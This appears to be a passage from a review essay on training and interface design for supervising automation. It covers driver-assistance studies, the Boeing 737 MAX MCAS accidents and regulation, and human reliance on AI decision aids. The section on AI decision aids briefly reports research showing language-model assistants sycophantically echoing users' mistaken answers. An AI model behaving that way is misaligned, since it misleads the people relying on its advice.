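In Feary and colleagues' first result, training raised pilots' scores from 79% to 86%, and adding the display raised them to 91%. No group had the display without training, so the data fit three possibilities. If the two effects simply add, pilots given only the display would have scored about 84%. If the display can replace the training, they would have scored about 91%. If the display is useless to someone who has not learned to read it, they would have stayed near 79%.

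The other experiments suggest dependence, at least for limits that the system can sense. What people have learned affects which parts of a display they look at and how they interpret them. Spain and Bliss's result is direct evidence of this, and Mueller and colleagues' finding about which parts of the display people used is consistent with it. The tutor experiment also suggests some substitution, since drivers who started with only a brochure learned through practice what the others had already learned from the tutor.

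Two methods may cover no more limits than one. An introduction and a fuller display both failed to help people notice a missed vehicle, and there is no reason to expect that merely combining them would help. Ebadi's practice program is more promising for such cases because it trains drivers to act without a request.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compared calm operators with stressed ones, and the longest delay was two weeks. A fuller test would vary training, display, stress and the novelty of the failure together. With two versions of each, there would be 16 groups.

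An experiment could first teach all the drivers that they must supervise the car. Half would then practise responding to a few named limits in varied scenes. Half would have an icon showing only that the automation was on, and the rest a continuous display of what it was tracking and how close it was to its limits. Six months later, half would drive in calm conditions and half under pressure from traffic. Half would meet a limit covered in the training, and half would meet one that nobody had mentioned. Both sets of failures would need to include some that the car did not signal, or the test would favour the display.

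An experiment that tests training and interface information together would need to expose every participant to the same automation failures. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) shows one way to do this. It fixed an AI's responses so that the AI failed predictably, then varied whether people reviewed the task context beforehand or received explanations during the task. In a driving experiment, the first failure would be the most informative, because drivers who have already experienced one are harder to surprise.

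An experiment with 512 people, 32 in each group, could detect a moderate interaction between training and the display, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Testing whether stress changes that interaction would take about four times as many people. A consortium of carmakers could afford such a study, but it would probably be too expensive for a university laboratory.

Advocates of training would expect practice to help most when the failure is silent and the display looks normal. Advocates of interface design would expect the display's advantage to grow after six months and under stress. Those who favor depending less on operators would expect many drivers to crash even with both methods, especially when the failure is new to them.

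## What happened in service: the Boeing 737 MAX and partially automated cars

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes came close to testing what people know about an automation limit when their lives are at stake, which no laboratory can do. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor made an automatic flight-control function push the nose down repeatedly.

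Investigators reconstructed in detail what the Lion Air pilots had learned and what their cockpit displayed. The record for cars with partial driving automation is of a different kind. It covers millions of owners, few of whom have studied the systems they supervise.

### What MCAS did

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both inquiries, explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted.

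Training costs influenced the design. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, Boeing needed MCAS partly so that the MAX would handle enough like its predecessor for pilots to switch to it without simulator training.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5°, which took about nine seconds at the normal rate of 0.27° per second. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds later. To keep it from restarting, they had to use two cutout switches on the control stand and then turn a wheel by hand to adjust the stabilizer.

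Unlike a driver whose adaptive cruise control misses a stopped car without warning, the MAX crews had many signs that something was wrong but little information about the cause.

### What the pilots could have known

Flight crew manuals and training did not mention MCAS. KNKT also found no procedure for dealing with a false angle-of-attack reading. Pilots had learned to use the cutout switches as part of the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, one that moves when nobody has commanded it. But the course for pilots moving to the MAX did not repeat this procedure, and no cockpit message connected it with what MCAS was doing.

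Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts and paused each time the pilots used their trim switches. In Rasmussen's terms, the pilots had a suitable rule but may not have recognised the situation it applied to.

The AOA DISAGREE alert could have pointed to the sensor, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft. It is meant to appear on the pilots' main display when the two angle-of-attack readings differ. KNKT explains that the certified design included the alert on every aircraft. The installed software, however, showed it only if the airline had also bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not. Aviation Today (2020) is therefore not quite right to describe the alert as a former purchase option. Neither Boeing nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American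 aircraft, noticed the error before the MAX entered service. Boeing later found it, decided that safety was not at risk, and scheduled a correction for the next display software update.

The missing AOA DISAGREE alert might have helped maintenance staff more than pilots. The day before the crash, a mechanic fitted a replacement sensor to the Lion Air aircraft that read about 21° too high. On the next flight, the crew saw warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and reported them. The maintenance instructions for those two warnings did not call for a test of the sensor's values, but the instructions for AOA DISAGREE did. KNKT thinks that if the alert had appeared, the crew would probably have reported it and engineers would then have found the faulty sensor. The alert would also have indicated a bad sensor to the pilots of flight 610, but it would not have identified MCAS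 or directed them to use the cutout switches.

### What the certification assumed

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to deal with an MCAS fault quickly and correctly. Its assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance at the time. The table compares those assumptions with what happened on Lion Air flight 610 and on the same aircraft's Lion Air flight the evening before.

| Assumption | What happened |
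|---|---|
| Pilots react within three seconds | The Lion Air captain pulled back on the controls in under two seconds but began trimming only after ten |
| Pilots recognise the problem and follow the runaway stabilizer procedure | The previous Lion Air crew needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand it, and the accident crew never did |
| Pilots trim away the force on the controls | The Lion Air first officer reversed about a tenth of one MCAS movement |
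| Repeated activations are no worse than one | MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes on flight 610 |

The three-second figure was a reasonable estimate of how soon pilots would react, but the previous crew took 73 times as long to understand the problem.

Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator, but the tests were easier than the real failure. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, without simulating the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with the stall warning or the airspeed and altitude messages that the same sensor would have caused. KNKT adds that the tests covered a stabilizer movement of 0.6°, although the final design allowed 2.5° at low speed.

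Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major failure may have a probability of up to one in 100,000, while a hazardous one must be below about one in ten million. The lower category also exempted Boeing from the more rigorous analyses that might have exposed the danger of depending on one sensor.

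The angle-of-attack sensors rarely failed. Boeing told KNKT of 25 false or unexpected stall warnings on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or roughly one per ten million hours, and most were caused by angle-of-attack failures. KNKT estimated a higher rate for the MAX, one failure per million hours, but that estimate depends on a single event. The larger mistake was to assume that pilots would manage such a failure, because that assumption justified a design in which no second sensor checked the first.

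### What the crews faced

As flight 610 left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The crew therefore already had conflicting information when MCAS activated, after they retracted the flaps.

The captain asked the first officer to perform the steps for unreliable airspeed from memory. The first officer did not, and he needed about four minutes and a repeated request to find the checklist and start reading it. KNKT connects the delay with weaknesses already noted in his training record. But even a quicker pilot might have learned little from the checklist. It called for comparing airspeeds once the aircraft was stable and in trim, and MCAS prevented the aircraft from reaching that state. The two airspeeds also differed by about 15 knots, less than the 20-knot difference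 that the checklist treated as unreliable.

Meanwhile, the captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming the nose back up after each MCAS activation. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining the need to keep doing this. MCAS moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer moved it back only to 3.6. With further activations, the pull needed on the control column rose to 103 pounds, well above the short-term certification limit of 75 pounds. The crew had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency, so air traffic control gave them eight heading changes, which added to their workload.

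The crew on the previous evening had the same fault and landed safely at Jakarta. They knew no more about MCAS than the next crew did, but an engineer had told them about the new sensor, and KNKT thinks this may have helped them identify the problem. The captain turned the stabilizer's electric motor off with the cutout switches, turned it on again, saw the problem return and left it off for the rest of the flight. His report mentioned the disagreeing instruments but not the stall warning or the cutout switches. The next crew could have learned from a fuller report that turning the motor off had stopped the problem. Their conversation before take-off contains no sign that they knew about any of the earlier problems.

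The Ethiopian crew had more information. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to move the cutout switches and leave them there. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

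Four months later, the Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest they used them after the second activation. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was working again, which suggests someone had restored power to it. Five seconds after two brief attempts to trim the nose up, MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the aircraft began its final dive.

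This is important evidence against relying on a written bulletin, because the pilots seem to have remembered the right switches, but that was only part of what they had to do. The bulletin did not include simulator practice, so this is not evidence against such practice.

Investigators disagree about how much to blame the crew. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB responded that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. Both findings can be true, because a procedure that works in theory may still demand more than a manufacturer should expect of pilots who are pulling hard on the controls amid false warnings.

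### Too many alerts at once

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019, before either country had published its final report. In three, which concern the assumptions about pilots, it asked the FAA to make Boeing, and then other manufacturers, consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. In two more, it asked for better ways to test whether pilots will respond as expected, and for rules that require manufacturers to use them. In the last two, it asked for standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots the most urgent action when many alerts appear together, and for airliners to be fitted with these tools.

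The reasoning behind the last two applies well beyond the MAX. In a highly connected aircraft, one broken sensor can disturb several systems, each of which produces its own alert. The pilots have to work backwards from the alerts to a common cause. The NTSB compares the MAX crashes with the loss of the Air France A330 in 2009, where a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked airspeed sensors. Endsley, a human factors researcher, told Congress that the MAX accidents involved problems in both the design of the pilots' interface and the process that produced it.

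US regulations already required alerts to help the crew identify a problem and decide what to do, and to be intelligible even when several appear together. But the 737's alerting system descends from a much older design. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that, after a two-year grace period, barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern alerting system. When the period ended, Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting certification, the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

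As conditions of the exemption, Boeing has to add an improved source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Existing MAX aircraft must receive both within three years of the MAX 10's certification. Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots who fly several versions of the 737 are safer with the same alerts in each. This training concern is sensible, but a similar wish for commonality had helped to produce MCAS.

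### Why the repair does not settle the argument

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new flight control and display software, new crew procedures, wiring changes, a sensor test and a flight without passengers. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) adds that airlines had to provide approved training on MCAS, including simulator practice in responding to its failures.

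| What changed | How it changed | What it means for pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control software | MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and can no longer overpower the control column | They no longer have to diagnose and stop a repeated fault |
| Display software | AOA DISAGREE works on every MAX | They can see that one of the sensors is wrong |
| Manuals and checklists | New and revised procedures | They have a written response to the failure |
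| Training | Lessons on MCAS and simulator sessions | They have practised that response |

In September 2020 the FAA and foreign regulators, including Brazil's and Canada's, jointly tested the proposed checklists and training (FAA, 2020). EASA, the European aviation regulator, called its own list of measures "a combination package, complete only in its entirety".

Changing the software and the training together was a responsible way to repair the aircraft, but it makes the case useless for comparing the two methods. No airline flew the MAX with only one of the changes, so if pilots now handle a sensor failure well, nobody can tell from the accident record how much each change contributed.

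With the new software, the sensor fault on flight 610 would disable MCAS instead of triggering it. A crew who had never heard of MCAS would probably survive that failure, as long as they could fly with a shaking control column and disagreeing instruments. This engineering change is some reason to depend less on operators' knowledge, but crews still need training and displays to handle the confusing alerts that the same sensor can produce.

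### How car owners learn

Unlike the 737 MAX, partially automated cars stayed in service even when their drivers did not understand them. Most owners learn about partial driving automation by trial and error, as the AAA Foundation notes in its 2025 summary of research by Greatbatch and colleagues. Trial and error can teach a driver how to switch a system on and what it usually does, but it is a poor way to learn about a rare limit because the driver's first encounter with that limit may be a crash.

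Uhlving, Høye and Weyde (2024), in *How do Car Owners Familiarize and Adapt to Unfamiliar Vehicle Technologies?*, interviewed eight drivers and six people from car rental, car sharing, insurance and motoring organisations in Norway. Dealers and rental companies usually gave no training, and the drivers did not look for it in manuals or online. One participant found a system hard to remember and did not bother to learn it. Another said there were still things he did not know after half a year with his car.

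The drivers also had to prepare an unfamiliar car for a journey. They adjusted the mirrors and seats, but only one of the eight checked which assistance systems were on and how to control them. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but the interviews do show that drivers can be unaware of a system's limits because they do not know the system exists. Tests of automation limits can miss this. Some customers returned cars as faulty because the steering wheel had jerked, when lane keeping assistance was working as designed.

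The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety is now trying to measure the problem on a larger scale. Its *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026) describes a survey project that runs until mid-2027 and could become a regular check on what drivers know.

### Lessons that drivers chose to take

Greatbatch and colleagues studied what kind of training drivers would use voluntarily. They began with a workshop of experts and four focus groups of owners. The owners wanted training that was easy to use and let them set the pace. They liked learning in the car but rejected the idea of a demonstration by someone such as a dealer's employee.

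The researchers then asked people to drive a 2023 Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route and use its partial automation. They described the car as a prototype under study. Everyone had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the car offered the other half short interactive lessons at set points along the route. Nobody told the participants to use this material.

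More than 80% of participants offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and most appeared to pay attention. Participants were significantly more likely to report using these lessons than the video or the flip-book. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary drivers will accept training offered at the right moment.

The researchers measured whether people took part in the lessons, not what they learned or whether they supervised the car any better, so the result doesn't show that the lessons work. Taking part was also unusually easy, because the drivers were in a study and the researchers had chosen a quiet route and started each lesson on a straight stretch without merging traffic. A commercial version would have to find such moments by itself, and an owner late for work might skip every lesson. Still, the result makes the in-car tutor that Boelhouwer and colleagues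 tested more plausible as a product.

### The same system under two names

Many people first learn about a system from its advertising. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested how much the presentation matters. They introduced 90 drivers to the same Level 2 system, Super Cruise in a 2018 Cadillac, with the car's badges covered. Half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat material that stressed its convenience and capabilities. The other half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received cautious material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same safety information, and neither contained anything false. Within each half, a third of the drivers read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third saw a demonstration on the road.

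Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a motorway. Near the end of one stretch, the system reached the edge of the area where it could operate and handed control back.

| Measure | "DriveAssist" | "AutonoDrive" |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system did not respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it did not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
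| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to take the wheel | 6% | 23% |
| Thought the name overstated what the system could do | 11% | 42% |

The upbeat introduction made the AutonoDrive group more confident, before the drive, that the system would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, most of which it probably could not handle. That group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system. Yet 88 of the 90 drivers, across both groups, correctly said they had to watch the road and be ready to take over, so people can know their responsibility and still greatly overestimate what the car will do.

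The evidence about behaviour is less clear. Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so hands-free driving shows confidence in the system rather than misuse. The takeover result is weaker than it appears in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's two-page fact sheet, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), which presents very slow responses as more likely in the AutonoDrive group. In the full analysis, the researchers found no significant difference between the two names in the proportion of drivers who took more than four seconds (*p* = 0.22). Some drivers also took the wheel only because the researcher in the car told them to.

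The study cannot show how much of the effect came from the name, because the name and the rest of the introduction changed together. The AutonoDrive group as a whole overestimated the system, although 42% of its members thought the name was exaggerated.

Driving the car did not correct people's mistakes. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the system would definitely or probably slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high. Afterwards, 62% did. Singer and Jenness contrast this with a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which drivers who had received wrong information about adaptive cruise control came to understand it more accurately over three drives. The results probably differ because the motorway drive rarely exposed the system's limits. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have improved people's opinion of the system in general,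 including abilities it did not have.

People rated demonstrations the most useful way to learn how to switch the system on, but those who had seen one kept their feet away from the pedals the longest and were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds. A demonstration in which everything works may teach people to trust the system more than it teaches them to supervise it.

Outside the laboratory, many drivers start with expectations of this kind. *Report highlights risk of complacency with ADAS* (Butcher, 2020) cites an earlier AAA survey in which 40% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot and ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves.

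### What regulators have done about cars

American accident investigators have criticised both the drivers and the design of partial automation. In 2017 the NTSB cited overreliance on Tesla's Autopilot as a factor in a fatal crash. Board member Christopher Hart worried that drivers might conclude from the name that they "need not pay any attention". The NTSB asked carmakers to prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for, and to find better ways to check whether drivers were engaged.

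*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) discusses a later case, the death of the Apple engineer Walter Huang in California in 2018. His Tesla drifted into a damaged highway barrier while driver assistance was on. Investigators again blamed both weaknesses in the design and overreliance by the driver. The NTSB can only recommend changes, while NHTSA can press for a recall.

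In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that required no garage visit or driver training. It made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and suspended drivers from using Autopilot if they repeatedly failed those checks.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation that had led to the recall. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system appeared to play a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard would have been visible for five seconds or more, longer than the 2.8 seconds in the braking example. On the same day, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars had crashed after receiving the update, and owners had to opt in to part of the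 remedy and could easily reverse it. In October 2025 the agency also began investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, after reports that it had run red lights and entered opposing lanes.

The recall treated misuse as a fault in the product, a significant change from telling drivers to be more careful. But the remedy was mainly more alerts and stricter monitoring, and similar reminders had not prevented the crashes on Volvo's test track.

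Regulators have also acted on product names. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". It gave the company time to change its marketing and avoid a suspension of its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 the department said that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, so the suspension did not take effect. Singer and Jenness's results suggest that dropping the name will help most if the rest of the sales material also becomes more cautious.

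UN Regulation 171 covers both interface design and what carmakers tell customers. Since September 2024, it has applied to systems that assist a driver with steering and speed in countries that recognise UN vehicle approvals, which do not include the United States. These systems must check that the driver is engaged, escalate their warnings if not, and become unavailable for the rest of the trip after repeated lapses. Carmakers must explain a system's limits clearly and may not describe it in a way that misleads customers about its abilities. Later amendments allow systems to begin some motorway manoeuvres without the driver asking, which gives drivers one more behaviour to understand.

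The regulation therefore uses all three approaches, as the return of the MAX did. It differs in the part about knowledge, where it requires the carmaker to offer information without requiring the driver to read it.

### People who can be made to train and people who cannot

Airline pilots may not fly the MAX with passengers until they have completed the required training. The airline pays for the training and tests whether they have learned from it. No comparable authority makes sure that car owners are trained before they use a Level 2 system. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that this leaves drivers legally and morally responsible for supervising automation without the training or clear role they need to do it well. China's new guidelines, which require carmakers to train users, are a step towards closing this gap, but a carmaker has less power over a customer than an airline has over an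 employee.

Employing operators does not solve everything. The Lion Air pilots, for example, could not learn about a function that their manuals left out. Mukherjee and colleagues also cite interviews by Chu and colleagues (2023) with 26 safety drivers, who are paid to supervise automated cars. They coped with the cars' weaknesses by taking over early and sharing tips with one another. The drivers' skill prevents crashes, but it can also hide a design fault from the people who could correct it. Something similar happened when the Lion Air captain who landed safely left the cutout switches out of his report.

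The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2026) describes consumer education as only one way to get people to use automation appropriately, which is a realistic view of what voluntary lessons can do.

Carmakers could make lessons compulsory by keeping Level 2 automation locked until each driver has completed one. The high completion rate in Greatbatch and colleagues' study suggests that many people would accept this. But a driver can finish a lesson without learning from it, so the lock would be of little use until someone has shown that the lesson helps drivers supervise the automation better on the road.

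## Communicating the limits of AI decision aids

A carmaker can list the limits it knows about, and a lesson based on that list stays correct until the car or its software changes. The limits of AI decision aids are harder to describe in advance. Many of these aids are now learned models, which are trained on large numbers of examples instead of following rules written by engineers. They advise a user who makes the final decision, such as a doctor diagnosing a patient or a bank employee assessing a loan application. Their limits are the cases in which the advice is wrong, and users need to tell those cases from the rest.

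Users of AI decision aids usually have more time than the driver in the braking example, and can often examine the evidence themselves. But an aid saves little work if they have to check every answer fully.

Misuse of such an aid means accepting incorrect advice, and disuse means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept all the advice of an accurate aid may perform well even if they cannot tell good advice from bad.

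### Errors that follow no simple rule

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 large language models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On single tries, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

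Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions also aren't typical of ordinary use, because the researchers built them from ones that at least one model had got wrong. Still, the result shows why a user cannot learn a model's limits by trying it once, since a model that answers one question correctly may get a slightly different one wrong.

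Trainers need to be able to name the condition under which a system fails, such as fog or a stopped car. Kelly and colleagues found a broad pattern in which 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, but a user who knows that models sometimes misread pictures still doesn't know which ones. Most such errors are therefore either of a known kind but undetected when they occur, or unforeseen, and a wrong answer may read as smoothly as a right one.

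Lessons also go out of date when the model changes. In the two medical trials described below, doctors used ChatGPT-4o in 2025 and ChatGPT-5.1 in the follow-up. A course about the first model's mistakes would have needed retesting before being taught to users of the second.

### Introductory lessons about model errors

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the writing of such lessons. They first recorded how people performed with and without an AI's advice. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, and people learned each description along with a rule to use or ignore the AI in those cases.

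The researchers also tried an interface version that recommended on screen, case by case, whether to use the AI's answer. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, and the other was to answer multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Support | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
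|---|---|---|
| AI advice only | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Lesson | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| On-screen recommendations | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Lesson and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Only the lesson about traffic lights produced a statistically significant improvement over advice alone. This experiment is one of the few to vary both training and interface information, and it gives no sign that their effects add up. But every participant saw a card describing the AI's accuracy, so even the advice-only group had some information about the AI's limits.

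The lesson may have failed in the second task because people could already tell from the interface when to be careful. Mozannar and colleagues think people got this cue from GPT-3.5's one-sentence explanations, which often stated that the answer was unclear. The researchers did not report separately how often people wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected the AI's answers, so the gain with traffic lights could have come from reducing either error. In their earlier work, only half the learners could accurately describe where a simulated AI went wrong, and those who could performed significantly better.

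*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) investigates why teaching people about a model's error patterns has often disappointed. In two datasets, it found sizeable groups of questions on which a language model was error-prone, so there are patterns to teach, but automated methods need to get better at finding them. People who learned the patterns became better at anticipating errors, but the accuracy of person and model together did not improve. In the AAA Foundation's experiments, drivers' knowledge likewise improved but their behaviour did not. AI advice poses an additional difficulty, because someone who correctly suspects that an answer is wrong may not know the right one.

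Training can also improve the advice a language model gives, since users write the questions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied how models tend to agree with users who are wrong. Sixty people ranked items in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After they were trained to write prompts, the assistant's advice copied their mistaken rankings less often. But the training did not stop errors from spreading through the conversation, and the researchers concluded that the system also needed changes.

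### Trained physicians and erroneous advice

The best-known trial of trained professionals is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. The other 22 physicians received recommendations without errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

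| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | -14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | -18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected scores only on those three, the reasoning score on them fell by about 28 points. This is strong evidence that a substantial course does not make doctors immune to bad advice, even when they are free to ignore it.

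Both groups had taken the course, so the study compared good advice with bad and does not show that the course failed. An untrained group might have done much worse with the same errors. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give flawed advice to physicians who had taken the course and to physicians who had not.

The trial also does not show how much of the loss came from wrong acceptance. Physicians in the comparison group had correct advice on every case, which may have raised their scores. A physician who spotted and ignored all three errors would still have lacked correct advice on those cases. A third group working without AI would have made it possible to separate the harm done by bad advice from the effect of lacking good advice. The trial did not report wrong rejection either.

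### Warnings on individual answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested an interface remedy. The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group saw only this advice, while the other also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings, which the researchers averaged.

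Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. All of them had been trained, so this is good evidence that information about individual answers can help people who have already taken a course. However, the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, and the overall score does not show whether they wrongly accepted fewer answers or wrongly rejected fewer. The traffic light is the more likely cause of the improvement, since McGuirl and Sarter's pilots also did better when they saw an icing aid's changing confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability.

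Two features of the trial probably make the warnings look more useful than they are. The researchers inserted the errors, and three other models may detect an inserted error more easily than a mistake they would all make. Errors were also very common. If a warning appears on 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, its meaning depends on the aid's accuracy, as the table shows.

| In 1,000 answers | Aid wrong half the time | Aid wrong 5% of the time |
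|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a warning | 400 | 40 |
| Right answers with a warning | 50 | 95 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 89% | 30% |
| Wrong answers without a warning | 100 | 10 |

With the more accurate aid, most warnings are false, so doctors may start to ignore them, as drivers might. The warnings could still be worthwhile, because doctors would need to double-check only 135 answers instead of 1,000. But ten wrong answers would carry no warning, and a doctor who treated a green light as proof that an answer was right would accept all ten.

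### Explanations and richer displays

Explanations often make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is good or bad, even though they give users reasoning to check for mistakes, which a coloured light does not. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with lay people as they judged how well tutors had responded to students. Written explanations made participants less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to accept wrong advice. Highlighting the relevant words made no notable difference to how often they rejected correct advice.

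*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same trade-off between the two errors when it tested four interfaces with progressively richer displays of an AI's advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials. With the plainest interface, people rejected 32.2% of correct advice and accepted 56.2% of incorrect advice. With the richest, they rejected 22.6% and accepted 64.6%. Their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect, measured by *d*′, rose only slightly, from about 0.3 to 0.4.

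Overall accuracy nevertheless rose from about 62% to 67%, because users followed the aid more often and it was usually right. Always following it would have given 75% accuracy. If the aid had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy. A company could therefore report that an explanation improved decisions even if it made users worse at catching the errors that matter most.

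Showing alternatives has a similar weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. A second answer shows people that the first is uncertain, but not which one is right.

Part of the problem is that people judge AI advice by the wrong signs. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered quiz questions with AI help and found that the explanation features people trusted were not the ones that predicted a correct answer. The teams generally used the AI well. They failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer,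 the rate at which teams wrongly rejected correct advice rose to 64.5%. Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right if models tend to repeat users' beliefs, as Koyuturk and colleagues' assistant did.

Confidence displays and explanations can help in medicine. A scoping review of 57 studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, identified 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Good explanations and signals of confidence were among the factors that influenced this match, although three of the 11 studies also reported over-reliance or related biases. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. Few studies in that review measured clinicians' decisions as well as their accuracy, so it is often unclear why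 AI assistance succeeded or failed.

### Professional experience

Experienced users can often judge a case for themselves, which gives them some protection from wrong suggestions even if they know nothing about the model. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

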